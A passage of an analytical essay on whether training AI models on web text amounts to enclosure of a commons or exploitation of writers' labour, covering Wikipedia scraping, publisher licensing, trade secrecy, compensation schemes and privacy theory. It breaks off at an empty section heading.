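
The damage to these communities comes mostly from low-quality machine-written submissions. Wikipedia has prohibited nearly all contributions made with language models because so many were unacceptable. The preprint server arXiv has tightened its rules on review articles in computer science and limited how often people may submit. Maintainers of free software have to deal with large numbers of worthless code changes and security reports. Williams also cites a count of more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles published in 2025.

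The argument for enclosure is strongest when it concerns Wikipedia's reviewers, because their time is limited and AI-generated submissions use it up. But AI companies do not send most of these submissions and gain little from them. They may even lose, since they train on Wikipedia. A landowner who ended common grazing got the land, but an AI company that makes Wikipedia harder to maintain is more like a factory that poisons a fishery, because it damages a shared resource without acquiring it.

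The new rules also allow a more hopeful reading than Williams's. Ostrom found that commons last when their members police the boundaries, and Wikipedia's ban does that. Williams calls the effect on volunteers' motivation "dire" but doesn't say how many have stopped contributing.

### Wikipedia's servers and readers

Wikimedia's figures give a better idea of the damage. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025), by Wikimedia Foundation staff, reports that the bandwidth used to download images and video grew by 50 per cent from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the increase came from programs scraping Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million free media files. When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and some of the Foundation's internet connections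 filled up for about an hour because the scrapers had left less room for a surge.

Bots make up about 35 per cent of the Wikimedia Foundation's page views but at least 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. The Foundation keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres near its readers, who tend to want the same few pages. Crawlers request everything, including articles that nobody has opened for a long time, which the main data centre has to send out each time. Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* puts automated traffic at more than 88 billion views in 2025. Free software projects have the same problem, according to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025), and unlike some commercial publishers they cannot realistically go to court.

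Here scrapers do take up a resource that others then cannot use, and Wikipedia's donors pay for it. But this is overgrazing rather than enclosure, because an overgrazed pasture is still a common. Supporters of enclosure used overgrazing as a reason to put up fences.

Fewer people are visiting Wikipedia. According to Pew, the Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8 per cent in a year. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, cites an outside estimate that monthly visits fell by 23 per cent between 2022 and 2025. The article's writer doubts that AI summaries are the main reason and thinks the change is generational.

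Researchers have looked most closely at AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington finding that they reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5 per cent, although Google disputes the measure. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) explains that the summaries could instead have sent Wikipedia more readers, because they cite it more often than most other sources.

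The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) wrote in its draft plan for the coming year that nearly 90 per cent of Wikipedia's visitors have historically come through Google. If so, losing 5 per cent of Google referrals would reduce visits by 4 or 5 per cent, and other causes would account for much of the decline. Chatbots are probably among them, but *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), a history of the English Wikipedia, finds only that earlier studies "loosely suggest" a drop in page views after ChatGPT's release.

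Wikipedia recruits its volunteers from its readers. According to the Foundation's plan, about 1.5 billion people read it each month, 7.7 million give money and 273,000 edit. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Foundation's warning that with fewer visits, "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content." If the number of editors fell in step with page views, an 8 per cent fall would mean about 22,000 fewer. Nobody has shown that this is happening, and volunteers were complaining well before ChatGPT that too few people were replacing the most experienced editors.

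### Paid access and the right to copy everything

The Foundation also runs a commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells companies fast and reliable feeds of content that anyone may copy for free. Wikimedia Enterprise reports revenue of $8.3 million for the financial year 2024–25, up from $3.4 million the year before. The 2024–25 revenue came from 13 customers, some still on trial, and made up 4 per cent of the Foundation's income. TechInformed's *Wikimedia Enterprise brings Amazon, Meta and Microsoft into paid Wikipedia data access* also names Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers.

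Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, find these deals "uncomfortably close to enclosure". They want heavy commercial users to pay a levy, but think payment becomes enclosure when the terms are opaque, a few companies supply most of the money and the volunteers have no say. They also claim that the Foundation began to pursue licensing deals only after the scraping became unsustainable in late 2025. That cannot be right, since the service was already earning millions by then. The AI companies supply 4 per cent of the Foundation's income, so they do not yet have much power over Wikipedia. Khattar and Kostakis propose a cap on any one customer's share, which would be easier to introduce now than later.

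Wikipedia could actually be enclosed if free access narrowed while paid access stayed open. A Signpost contributor who writes as HaeB raised this possibility in reply to Mueller and colleagues. The Wikimedia Foundation has long let people download Wikipedia's text in bulk, but for over a decade it has offered no public bulk copy of the media files. In April 2025 it asked automated users to download media at no more than 25 megabits per second. At that speed, copying Wikipedia's text, images and other files, which Pew puts at 775 terabytes, would take nearly eight years.

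The limit affects what Wikipedians call the right to fork, which is the right to copy the whole project and run it elsewhere. Few people use it, but it keeps the Foundation accountable. A group of Spanish contributors left in 2002, partly over worries about advertising, and HaeB thinks the threat of another departure is a major reason why Wikipedia still carries no advertisements. The Foundation's staff answered that they did not mean to block all downloads and would make exceptions. They added that scrapers also take material that is already available in bulk, so a new bulk download would not solve the problem.

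Companies can fork Wikipedia as well. Elon Musk's xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025, copying some Wikipedia pages and having AI rewrite others. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found that the number of references on a page was the best predictor that the AI had rewritten it. The share-alike licence allows such a copy as long as xAI follows its terms, and the original pages remain on Wikipedia.

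### Publishers and platforms that sell shared work

Commercial publishers resemble the English landowner much more closely. Williams describes their long effort to gain control of the research literature and then make themselves indispensable to everything else researchers do. They had reached a stalemate because they owned the articles but could not control the people who wrote them.

AI companies are new customers for academic publishers' articles. Tvorun-Dunn reports that Wiley earned $44 million in 2024 from confidential AI licences, and that Taylor & Francis earned $75 million, including at least $10 million from Microsoft. Wiley made about five times as much as Wikimedia did from paid access. Taylor & Francis's parent company described its Microsoft deal as non-exclusive, but in practice even non-exclusive licences exclude anyone who cannot pay for a catalogue.

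Tvorun-Dunn's view that the authors' contracts resulted from an earlier dispossession has some force. A young researcher who refuses to sign cannot publish in the journals that hiring committees look at, and authors who signed twenty years ago had no idea that anyone would sell their articles as training data. But the pressure comes from universities and funders as much as from publishers. Scholars also get publication and standing in return, and many can post a free version of the same article. The contracts were a hard bargain, but comparing them with the Highland evictions would be an exaggeration.

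Academic research has still been enclosed, because a few publishers charge the public, universities and now AI developers for work that researchers did together, many of them on public salaries. Publishers began restricting access decades before ChatGPT, and AI has made the restricted work more valuable. Tvorun-Dunn does not want tighter restrictions, and thinks the benefit of open-access publishing outweighs the drawback that companies can easily scrape it.

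More recently, platforms have restricted the copying of what their users write. Reddit's users write its posts and volunteers moderate them, but the company decides who may copy them. In 2024, after signing a licensing deal with Google, Reddit blocked search engines and other crawlers that had no agreement with it. The next year it restricted the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, to little more than the site's home page, because AI companies had been collecting Reddit posts from the archive. Reddit was never fully a commons, because its users could not change the company's rules. But the restrictions left the public with fewer ways to search and preserve the posts, and made access to them something the company could sell.

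### Secrecy around the models

In *The Third Enclosure Movement*, Katyal, Morten and Dean look for enclosure in trade secret law, which protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, provided that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Trade secrecy has become the main form of intellectual property protection for generative AI because copyright and patents only partly cover these systems. A company decides for itself what counts as a trade secret, without having to register it, and nobody examines the decision unless there is a lawsuit. Companies apply this protection to their training data as well as their algorithms and system designs, so a selection of pages that anyone could once read becomes confidential.

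OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts forbid customers to use model output to develop competing models, and in January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done so. Companies that rely on fair use to train on other people's writing are trying to stop others from training on their models' writing. These positions conflict less in law than they seem to, because a contract binds customers but not someone who finds the same text on a public page. Writers can post terms too, but the Hamburg photographer's case showed how little protection those terms may give.

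Aykutalp and Çelik (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as the common*, regard the methods and accumulated knowledge behind AI as a shared inheritance, and call closed products such as ChatGPT and Gemini a new practice of enclosure. They are right to locate the enclosure in the products, but it shuts people out of less than English enclosure did. A hedge kept villagers off the field itself, whereas a secret model leaves everyone free to read the original text, and a rival may train another model on it. Most people can't do so because chips and engineers cost too much.

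On the fourth condition, an AI company has exclusive control of what it made from the commons but not of the commons itself. The seed patents Harvey discusses go further, because they can restrict what farmers do with material those farmers helped develop.

### Open weights and published proofs

If enclosure depends on secrecy, publishing a model's weights should reverse it. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so anyone could download and run them. But Meta had taken books from shadow libraries, and the writers had no more say than those whose books Anthropic took. Llama meets the condition of taking outside exchange but largely fails the condition of exclusive control.

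Models with published weights still partly fit the enclosure comparison. Meta's Llama licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and early versions forbade people to use the output to improve other language models. Garrido-Merchán lists "openwashing", the practice of claiming more openness than a product has, among the dangers facing an AI commons. Developers who publish weights usually keep the training data to themselves, so nobody else can check whose work is in the model or rebuild it.

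These models are nevertheless a substantial return to the public. The best of them, most of them Chinese, are only some months behind the strongest closed models, so training on common text does not have to end in private control. But the developers choose to publish them and can stop at any time, whereas a commons belongs to people who have a say in its rules. An open model can also draw readers away from Wikipedia just as a closed one does. BigScience, a collaboration of researchers who trained an openly licensed model on a public supercomputer, came closer to Ostrom's idea, though its model never matched the leading companies' products.

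AI companies have also given away results. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Any mathematician can build on them. Given such results, Williams considers comparing AI companies to fertiliser companies, whose products make land more productive. Williams rejects the comparison mainly because AI companies seek fortunes and most scholars do not. That is a weak reason, because a supplier's wealth does not make a farmer worse off if the harvest has doubled.

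The way OpenAI got the results fits the enclosure comparison better. It used an unreleased model, so the public received the proofs but the company kept the means of producing more. Mathematicians never had that model, so nobody took it from them, but they would come to depend on OpenAI if it became necessary for their work.

### Scraping or secrecy

Khattar and Kostakis describe the scraping itself as extraction, and Williams regards it as differing from theft only in its mechanism. Katyal and colleagues put more of the blame on what companies conceal. Two hypothetical cases help separate these views. Suppose a university trains a model on all of Wikipedia and publishes the weights, data and code. It has scraped as much as any company, but nobody has less access to anything than before. Suppose instead that a company pays its own staff to write all its training text and keeps the model secret.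 The company has a private product but has taken nothing from a commons.

Private control of something made from common material requires both scraping and secrecy. Even when a company does both, the encyclopedia it scraped stays intact alongside the private model, as Williams concedes. Enclosure in the strict sense also requires that people lose some of the access they had.

Katyal and colleagues describe how the public web could be enclosed. Companies train on public pages and hide what they do with them, so the owners respond with paywalls, stricter terms of service and robots.txt files that disallow crawlers. Most leading news sites already block at least one training crawler. Each owner has good reason to put up barriers, but they also stop researchers and archives that never trained a model. Owners then sell licences one by one, and eventually anyone who wants to study a large body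 of text has to bargain with too many owners for the project to be worth starting.

The Reddit case supports this account. There is much less evidence from true commons, because Wikipedia and free software are still open to anyone. The closest Wikipedia has come to enclosure is limiting media downloads. In the cases that do look like enclosure, a publisher or platform restricted access, and AI companies either provoked the restriction or provided the money.

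Who is right makes a practical difference. People who blame the scraping tend to ask for consent and payment, which would help novelists but would also restrict access to more text, and the richest developers could most easily afford to pay for that access. Katyal and colleagues propose making companies disclose their training data and creating a fair use exception to trade secrecy. That would keep more text open, but it would pay no one. The levy that Khattar and Kostakis want addresses a narrower problem, the cost of running the commons. Wikimedia's paid feeds already work in roughly this way, though companies can still download the whole text of Wikipedia for free.

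## Dispossession or unpaid labour

Many writers who object to AI training ask for money, so their complaint may be closer to that of an underpaid worker than to that of a commoner who lost the pasture and wanted it back. The worker's complaint is about what Marxists call exploitation, which means gaining from people's labour by paying them less than the value they produce.

*Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), a paper on how Marxists analyse work, explains the idea by dividing up the working day. If a worker on an eight-hour day produces value equal to the day's wage in five hours, the employer keeps what the worker produces in the other three. On this theory, exploitation is easy to miss because the employer need not cheat or threaten anyone and the contract looks like a fair trade.

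### Nichols on the things people make

Nichols gives the most careful reason for preferring exploitation to dispossession here. Many Marxists define dispossession as taking the means of production, which include machines and computers as well as land. But earlier workers made the machines and computers. If a few people own most of them, Nichols thinks the simplest explanation is that employers kept much of what those workers made, so the concept of dispossession isn't needed.

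If we trace a machine back to its steel, and the steel to its ore, we eventually reach something that no worker produced. Nichols calls this the productive power of nature, and he thinks Marx called it "land". Marx described the earth as humanity's "original tool house" because it supplied the first stones for cutting and grinding. Only the taking of that power needs a separate concept of dispossession, and text, like machines, is a product of labour.

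Nichols's own sources draw the line less sharply. In a passage he quotes from Marx's notebooks, capitalism breaks the worker's tie to the soil and also ends the relations in which the worker "appears as proprietor of the instrument". People make instruments, such as looms. Nichols also accepts that nature, as people meet it, is partly the work of earlier generations. English villagers, for example, had cleared, drained and manured their farmland for centuries. A landlord can therefore take an asset that already contains a great deal of human labour.

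### Whether a language is like land

A defender of the dispossession claim could also accept the line and argue that language falls on nature's side of it. Living writers inherited English, along with a stock of stories and arguments, and could not work without it. Nichols says that Marx treats land as what makes producing goods possible. A language does the same for writing. Williams similarly holds that scientists are literally commoners because their way of life depends on a shared literature, though they are much better off than villagers were.

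This reply is right about what a model learns. Grammar, common knowledge and the usual shape of an argument come from what millions of writers share, and very little comes from what is original in any one of them. Nichols thinks that taking land forces people to leave it, but nobody loses a language when a company trains a model on it. So the comparison with land fails, because speakers are not separated from their language, even if Nichols is wrong to exclude everything that people have made. A small language whose speakers want to decide who may use it is a harder case, discussed in the section on colonialism.

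### The missing employer

Exploitation is also difficult to apply here, because in Marx's account it involves a relationship between worker and employer. The worker sells working time because there is no other way to make a living, and the employer directs the work. An AI company has no such relationship with most of the people whose text it scraped. Someone who wrote a gardening blog in 2009 may have done so for pleasure, and was not working for Anthropic, which did not exist until 2021.

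The concept fits better where there was a contract, and translators are probably the clearest case. Their clients often keep translation memories, which are databases that pair each original sentence with its translation. According to *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026), clients bought these translations as finished products, developers of language AI then trained their systems on them, and translators received almost none of the gains. The price the translators had agreed did not cover this later use, and translation systems now compete with them for work. Even here, the company that gains is often not the one that hired the translator.

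Employees have even less say. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) reports interviews with creative workers, and some who were employees did not think they could refuse to let their companies train models on what they produced. "They could do whatever they want with our code," one said. Everyone interviewed wanted payment if a developer trained on their work, but they disagreed about credit because some did not want their names attached to output they could not control.

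### Data as labour

People who use online services also have a relationship with the companies, though not one of employment. They get a free service, and the company gets their data. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, objected that companies treat this data as capital they create by watching willing people, and so ignore the users who produce it. They thought this gave users little reason to supply good data and left the gains to a few. They proposed treating data at least partly as labour, and hoped that competition, regulation or a movement of data workers would offset the power of a few dominant buyers. Two of the colleagues, Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl, worked at Microsoft.

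If data is labour, people can go on strike. *Data Leverage* (2020) describes how the public might press a company to change its behaviour by withholding data from it or redirecting the data to a competitor. Brent Hecht, who co-wrote the paper, is now Microsoft's Director of Applied Science, and his private remarks became news in September 2026.

On 17 September a court unsealed most of a 92-page brief by The New York Times and other news publishers, who are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. *'The largest theft of labor in human history'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the brief opens with two quotations from Hecht. In one document he wrote that people would come to see models hoovering up their work as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". In another he called it perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history".

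The remark lost some of its context as it spread. TechSpot's headline, *Microsoft exec says AI training might be the "largest labor theft in human history"* (2026), called Hecht an executive, while The Freelance, published by a branch of the British journalists' union, left out "perhaps" in its headline, *The 'largest theft of labor in human history'* (2026). Constantin points out that Hecht is a research scientist, not a board member or the chief executive. The "astonishing theft" sentence is a prediction about other people's reactions, and opposing lawyers chose both quotations. Hecht had also been writing about data as labour for years. The remark is therefore good evidence of what a specialist at Microsoft thought, but weak evidence of what the company believed. In court, Microsoft and OpenAI still rely on fair use.

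Hecht's phrase also mixes dispossession, which involves theft, with exploitation, which involves labour. In Marx's theory, employers who exploit workers do not steal from them, because the workers agreed to the wage. People who never agreed to work for a company, but whose past work it used anyway, are partly dispossessed and partly exploited.

According to another Microsoft document in the brief, quoted by Constantin, the company's AI content strategy "has started a 'doom loop'", because the finished product threatens the businesses that supply it with text. The publishers also cite Microsoft data in which Copilot cut click-throughs to news sites by up to 94 per cent. An employer normally has to pay workers enough to live on, or there will be no workers next year. An AI company that takes text from the web does not have to pay the people who produce it even that much, although it will want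 new text next year too.

### What the text would have cost to write

Whether the case meets the fifth condition, profitable use at little cost, depends partly on what the text is worth. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what a developer would have to pay people to write an equally large collection from scratch, and chose every assumption to keep the estimate low. Their writers produce 30 words a minute, a slow typing speed that allows no time for thought, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries.

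Thirty words a minute is 1,800 an hour, so at $3.85 an hour each word costs about a fifth of a cent. A 70,000-word novel takes 39 hours and costs about $150. A trillion words take 556 million hours and cost about $2.1 billion. Microsoft used 30 trillion tokens in the main phase of training MAI-Thinking-1. That is roughly 22.5 trillion words, which would cost $48 billion at this rate.

Kandpal and Raffel applied the method to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They compared each result with the model's estimated training cost, which covered hardware, energy and, for some models, staff. They say the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training, though their estimate for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, is 6,000 times. Real writing costs much more than their rate. They price the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth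 edition before printing.

They know of no payment to the people who wrote the web pages in these collections, so the "little cost" half of the condition is easy to meet. They found that the sums would exceed a year's revenue at three of the ten companies they examined, and a tenth of it at eight. These ratios have since changed for the leading companies. Anthropic's sales were running at about $47 billion a year by mid-2026, close to the price of a collection the size of Microsoft's.

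### Whether writers are owed that sum

Replacement cost measures what a developer saved by not hiring writers. It is a poor measure of what the company owes, because the novelist had already written the book and sold copies of it, and nobody had to write it again. The text is also non-rival, so every developer could use the same novel. If each owed the full replacement cost, the novelist would collect a wage for the same 39 hours from every company that trained on the book.

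Models can now write fiction cheaply, and as they produce more usable text, the cost of replacing human writing falls. Because the method uses that cost to measure the debt to the people whose writing made the models possible, it would also have the strange result that a company could reduce what it owes them by improving its models.

Replacement cost also doesn't answer the companies' comparison with human learning. In Kandpal and Raffel's example, an engineer who gets a raise after learning from a blog post owes the blogger nothing, however long the post took to write. Someone who thinks an AI company does owe the blogger has to point to some other difference, perhaps the company's scale or its competition with the writers.

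HarperCollins offered authors a one-time fee of $2,500 to include a book in a technology company's training data, according to *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025). That is about seventeen times Kandpal and Raffel's figure for a novel. But most text has no buyer. At Kandpal and Raffel's rate, someone who has written 100,000 words of forum posts would be due $214, and a developer seems unlikely to pay that to any one person.

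Paying each writer for what their text adds to the model seems fairer, but that contribution is hard to define when one text can replace another. Suppose that two collections of Welsh text are equally good, and that either one would enable a developer to sell a Welsh chatbot worth $100. The developer would lose nothing by removing either collection, because the other would remain. By that measure each collection is worth nothing, although together they are worth $100. One solution, from cooperative game theory (the mathematics of sharing joint gains), is to average what each collection adds over every order in which the developer could have acquired them. The first collection acquired adds $100 and the second adds nothing, so each is valued at $50.

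Researchers have tried to apply this idea to training data, but the calculation requires training a model repeatedly with different text left out. That is impossible at the scale of a large language model, and Kandpal and Raffel think the cheaper approximations are too unreliable to decide anyone's pay. The toy example still helps to explain why writers feel cheated and why companies, each of which could have done without any particular author, feel they owe nobody much.

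### Profits, losses and surplus capital

The companies also have to use the text to make money. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for that quarter as $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. OpenAI is much further from profit, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on quarterly revenue of $10 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026).

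A company can lose money and still meet the condition. A landlord who cleared a glen for sheep and then went bankrupt had still cleared it for profit. AI companies sell access to their models and intend to profit from it. Losses matter more to whether this counts as accumulation, since capital that never earns a return has not grown. But investors can gain long before a company makes a profit. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $965 billion by mid-2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (Timcke, 2026).

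AI investment also offers a test of Harvey's view that dispossession speeds up when capital lies idle. Timcke argues that the boom is an outlet for surplus capital. Private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $344.7 billion worldwide, more than double the year before. Timcke interprets these sums, along with high valuations and continuing losses, as a response to a long crisis of profitability rather than the start of a new period of growth.

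The size of the investment fits Harvey's view, but other details fit less well. Most of the money has gone into chips, data centres and electricity, which are expensive. Anthropic's filing listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A defender of Harvey can answer that the free text made the chips worth buying, which is true, but companies were taking text before most of the investment arrived. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on scraped text in 2020 with several million dollars' worth of computing, and Anthropic was downloading pirated books in 2021. Investors put in hundreds of billions only after the models had worked. Surplus capital may explain why companies have scraped so much since then, but not why they started.

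Timcke's evidence of a crisis is also too general. He relies on estimates that profit rates have been falling since 1950, or since the nineteenth century, and such a long decline cannot explain why the boom came when it did. Anthropic's growth also counts against the idea that investors are putting money into AI only because they cannot use it elsewhere, although OpenAI's losses support that idea. On balance, the surplus-capital test gives the dispossession claim little support, though Harvey's concept does not require a case to pass it.

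### Getting control back

The choice between dispossession and exploitation affects what writers should ask for. If companies dispossessed them, the obvious remedy is to give something back. Nichols notes that people who claim a right of return to land want to go home, not to have the land delivered to them. Writers still have their texts, so a company could return only control over how the texts are used. For text already used in training, that would mean training a new model without it or withdrawing the old one.

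For future models, developers could respect refusals by asking first or by training only on text that is out of copyright or licensed for free reuse, though neither approach would pay anyone. Kandpal and Raffel point out that existing opt-in collections, such as Mozilla's Common Voice, gather new material from people who know what it is for. Nobody has yet persuaded millions of people to opt in with old web pages. The largest collections of out-of-copyright and freely licensed text run to hundreds of billions or trillions of words, well short of Microsoft's 22.5 trillion, and they differ a good deal from ordinary web text.

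### Bargaining like a union

Treating writers as unpaid workers leads to demands for pay and bargaining rights. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that a writer who bargains alone will get almost nothing, because in a competitive market a price tends to fall to the cost of supplying one more unit, and another copy of a text costs almost nothing. They propose that journalists, researchers and artists pool the rights to their work and let a trusted organisation negotiate payment and permitted uses with AI companies. The Welsh example shows why this could work. Either collection's owner can safely be ignored alone, but the two owners together can hold out for a share of the $100.

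The main legal obstacle to collective bargaining is competition law, because independent sellers who agree on a price may be forming an illegal cartel. Vincent and colleagues want governments to promise not to prosecute such groups. The companies also already have copies of most of what people have published, so a strike could withhold only new text. To bargain, the group must keep its work away from companies that have not paid, which usually means keeping it away from other people too. That would add to the paywalls and blocked crawlers described in the section on the commons.

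Unions have had some success where there is an employer. Journalists at *Le Monde* won 25 per cent of the paper's revenue from AI deals through their union, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025).

### Licence fees

Charging a licence fee requires only a right that someone can sell, not a theory of dispossession or exploitation. Companies have signed many licensing deals, but the money seldom reaches writers. *The Economics of AI Training Data* finds that only seven of 24 major deals paid the people who created the material. News Corp's journalists, Reddit's users and Wiley's researchers were among those not paid. Individual writers are too small for developers to deal with, so publishers and platforms sell in bulk. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) adds that training licences do not cover the pages a chatbot fetches to answer a question, and concludes that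 how to pay most creators is an open problem.

The photo agency Shutterstock does pay its contributors, from a fund that shares out licensing revenue according to how much each person has supplied. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) warns that payment by volume can reward people for uploading large amounts of AI-generated material. A platform that cannot detect such material may pay for uploads that degrade its own collection. The European Union has considered a statutory licence, under which the law allows the use and requires a fee. This could compensate independent writers whom private deals leave out, but it would take away their right to refuse.

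*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) argues that payment may even hurt the people who receive it. If a developer pays novelists for good, well-organised text, it gets a better model of their work, and readers may then buy fewer novels. Each novelist still has reason to accept the fee, because refusing would not stop the others from selling.

### A levy or a public share

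If the value of training data comes mostly from what writers have in common, a tax may suit the case better than individual fees, since nobody would have to trace a sentence to its author. But it is hard to decide whom to tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a tax on whoever collects the data may miss the companies that profit most from it, while a tax on companies that sell AI products leaves the collectors untaxed and discourages scraping only indirectly. Taxing profits would not change how companies get their data, and at present it might not raise much money either, given OpenAI's losses. The paper suggests credits or exemptions for firms that pay creators or disclose their sources, which would give companies a reason to change their practices.

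A levy on revenue would not depend on the companies making a profit. One per cent of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is $270 million, or about $1.1 billion a year. Divided among the hundreds of millions of people who have written something on the web, that is a few dollars each per year. Kandpal and Raffel prefer a royalty of this general kind to an upfront payment, because small developers could afford it and contributors would gain if a model became very profitable.

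A public fund could also own shares. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). One per cent of that is $17.5 billion, more than eleven times what the company agreed to pay over pirated books. Such a fund would belong to everyone, so a novelist whose books a company had copied would get no more than someone who had never written anything. A government could spend the money on new journalism, fiction and reference works, which would help with the doom loop, but writers whose older works companies have already used might get nothing.

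## Personal text and the right to control it

A royalty or a public fund would do little for people who never wanted to sell their writing. Someone who described a miscarriage on a public forum may not care about a few dollars from an AI company, and may object to the company having the post at all.

### Licence terms and nearly worthless records

Others had already suggested that social media companies accumulate by dispossession, but Thatcher, O'Sullivan and Mahmoudi (2016), in *Data colonialism through accumulation by dispossession*, worked the idea out in full. They wrote about the data that phone apps collect, such as where people eat and whom they arrange to meet. To use an app, people accept a licence agreement that few read, in which the company claims rights over the data. Thatcher and colleagues argue that this leaves users "dispossessed of the right to control those data".

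A single record, such as a photo of a meal posted to Instagram, is worth almost nothing until the company links it to the user's other records and to those of millions of other people. The company can then sell predictions of what different kinds of people will buy. In return, users get services such as suggestions of nearby restaurants, but no access to the linked data. Thatcher and colleagues connect this with Harvey's theory of crisis by arguing that capital now expands into everyday life as it once expanded into new territory.

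It is debatable whether a company takes data outside exchange when the user has agreed to a licence. Thatcher and colleagues quote the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says that people click "yes" because the only other choice is to boycott the company. This argument is weak for a restaurant app, which most people can do without, but stronger for a service that their employer or school expects them to use. An unread licence has something in common with the trickery that Thomas More described, especially if the company can rewrite the terms later.

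The harder condition to meet is that people already held what was taken. Before the app, there was usually no record of where someone had lunch. The company created the record, so the user lost some privacy but not a record they already had.

The comparison fits personal text better here, because people write their posts before any AI company copies them. The point about value also applies, since no developer would pay much for one person's posts. The argument about licences applies to platforms that train on what their users write, as Anthropic does with Claude conversations unless the user has opted out. It doesn't apply to scraping, where there isn't even the appearance of an exchange, because someone who writes on their own website has made no agreement with Microsoft or Anthropic.

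Advertisers and developers of language models also want data for different purposes. Advertisers want to know about particular people, and Thatcher and colleagues cite firms that link more than 1,500 pieces of data about each person. A developer of language models wants patterns that many writers share, and usually doesn't need their names. Much of the force of the 2016 argument comes from companies building profiles of individuals, which training on text does not require.

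Thatcher and colleagues use "colonialism" as a metaphor for the taking of personal data, whereas Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, mean the word literally.

### Property and privacy

Dispossession means taking something people hold, and critics can object that the wrong in using personal text has little to do with possession. Someone who posted about a miscarriage would have just as much reason to complain if the forum's terms gave its owner the copyright in every post. The complaint is about privacy, which protects people whether or not they own the text.

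A defender of the comparison can point out that the first condition never required ownership, so control over information about oneself might count, as the commoners' customary rights did. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, lists "retaining control over one's own personal data" among the interests that AI training may affect.

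But this kind of control does not pass from one person to another as pasture did. A landowner who enclosed a common gained the grazing that the villagers lost. When a company copies a post, the writer loses some control over who knows about the miscarriage, but the company does not gain that control. It gets text that would have been just as useful to it if a stranger had written it about nobody in particular.

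*Creator of buzzy ChatGPT is sued for vacuuming up 'vast amounts'* (Xie and Poritz, 2023) describes an early lawsuit against OpenAI whose claims included both larceny and invasion of privacy. The anonymous plaintiffs accused the company of "theft" for scraping 300 billion words from the internet, including personal information. Of the two claims, only larceny requires property that someone can steal.

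### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of privacy that best fits already public text. Her *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) argued that surveillance can violate privacy even in public places. On this view, privacy means that information moves in ways that suit the setting where people shared it. Most people don't mind if their doctor sends their records to another doctor, but would mind if the doctor sold the records to a marketing company.

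Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, describes the norms of a setting in terms of the people involved, the type of information and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information passes. When someone applies for a mortgage, a credit bureau sends their credit record to the bank with their signed permission. If the bureau sent the same record to the applicant's landlord, it would break the norm. Control by the person concerned is only one transmission principle. Others include confidentiality, reciprocity and legal requirement, so people can lack control over information about themselves without anyone violating their privacy.

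Breaking a norm is not always wrong, because a new practice may be better than the old one. Nissenbaum therefore also compares the two practices by their effects on people's interests, their fairness and how well they serve the purposes of the setting. Secret ballots, for example, protect voters from intimidation and also protect the election itself.

Someone first has to decide which existing setting a new technology most resembles. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, recalls that scholars compared search engines to public libraries, and predicts that well-funded companies would usually win such arguments in court. The danger is real for AI training, because much depends on which comparison the judge accepts. The companies compare a model to a human reader, while a critic might compare it to a market research firm that records what people say in a café.

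*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) points out that the theory also relies on existing norms, so critics of a harmful practice have less to appeal to once everyone is used to it. Nissenbaum's comparison of effects and purposes partly answers this objection, because a norm that damages its own setting is not legitimate, however familiar it is.

Contextual integrity concerns the movement of information about people, and training may move very little of it. If a model learns from a million posts how people express sympathy, its users learn nothing about any one writer. The privacy complaint is then about the copy in the company's files and the chance that the model will repeat a detail from someone's post.

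### What audits have found

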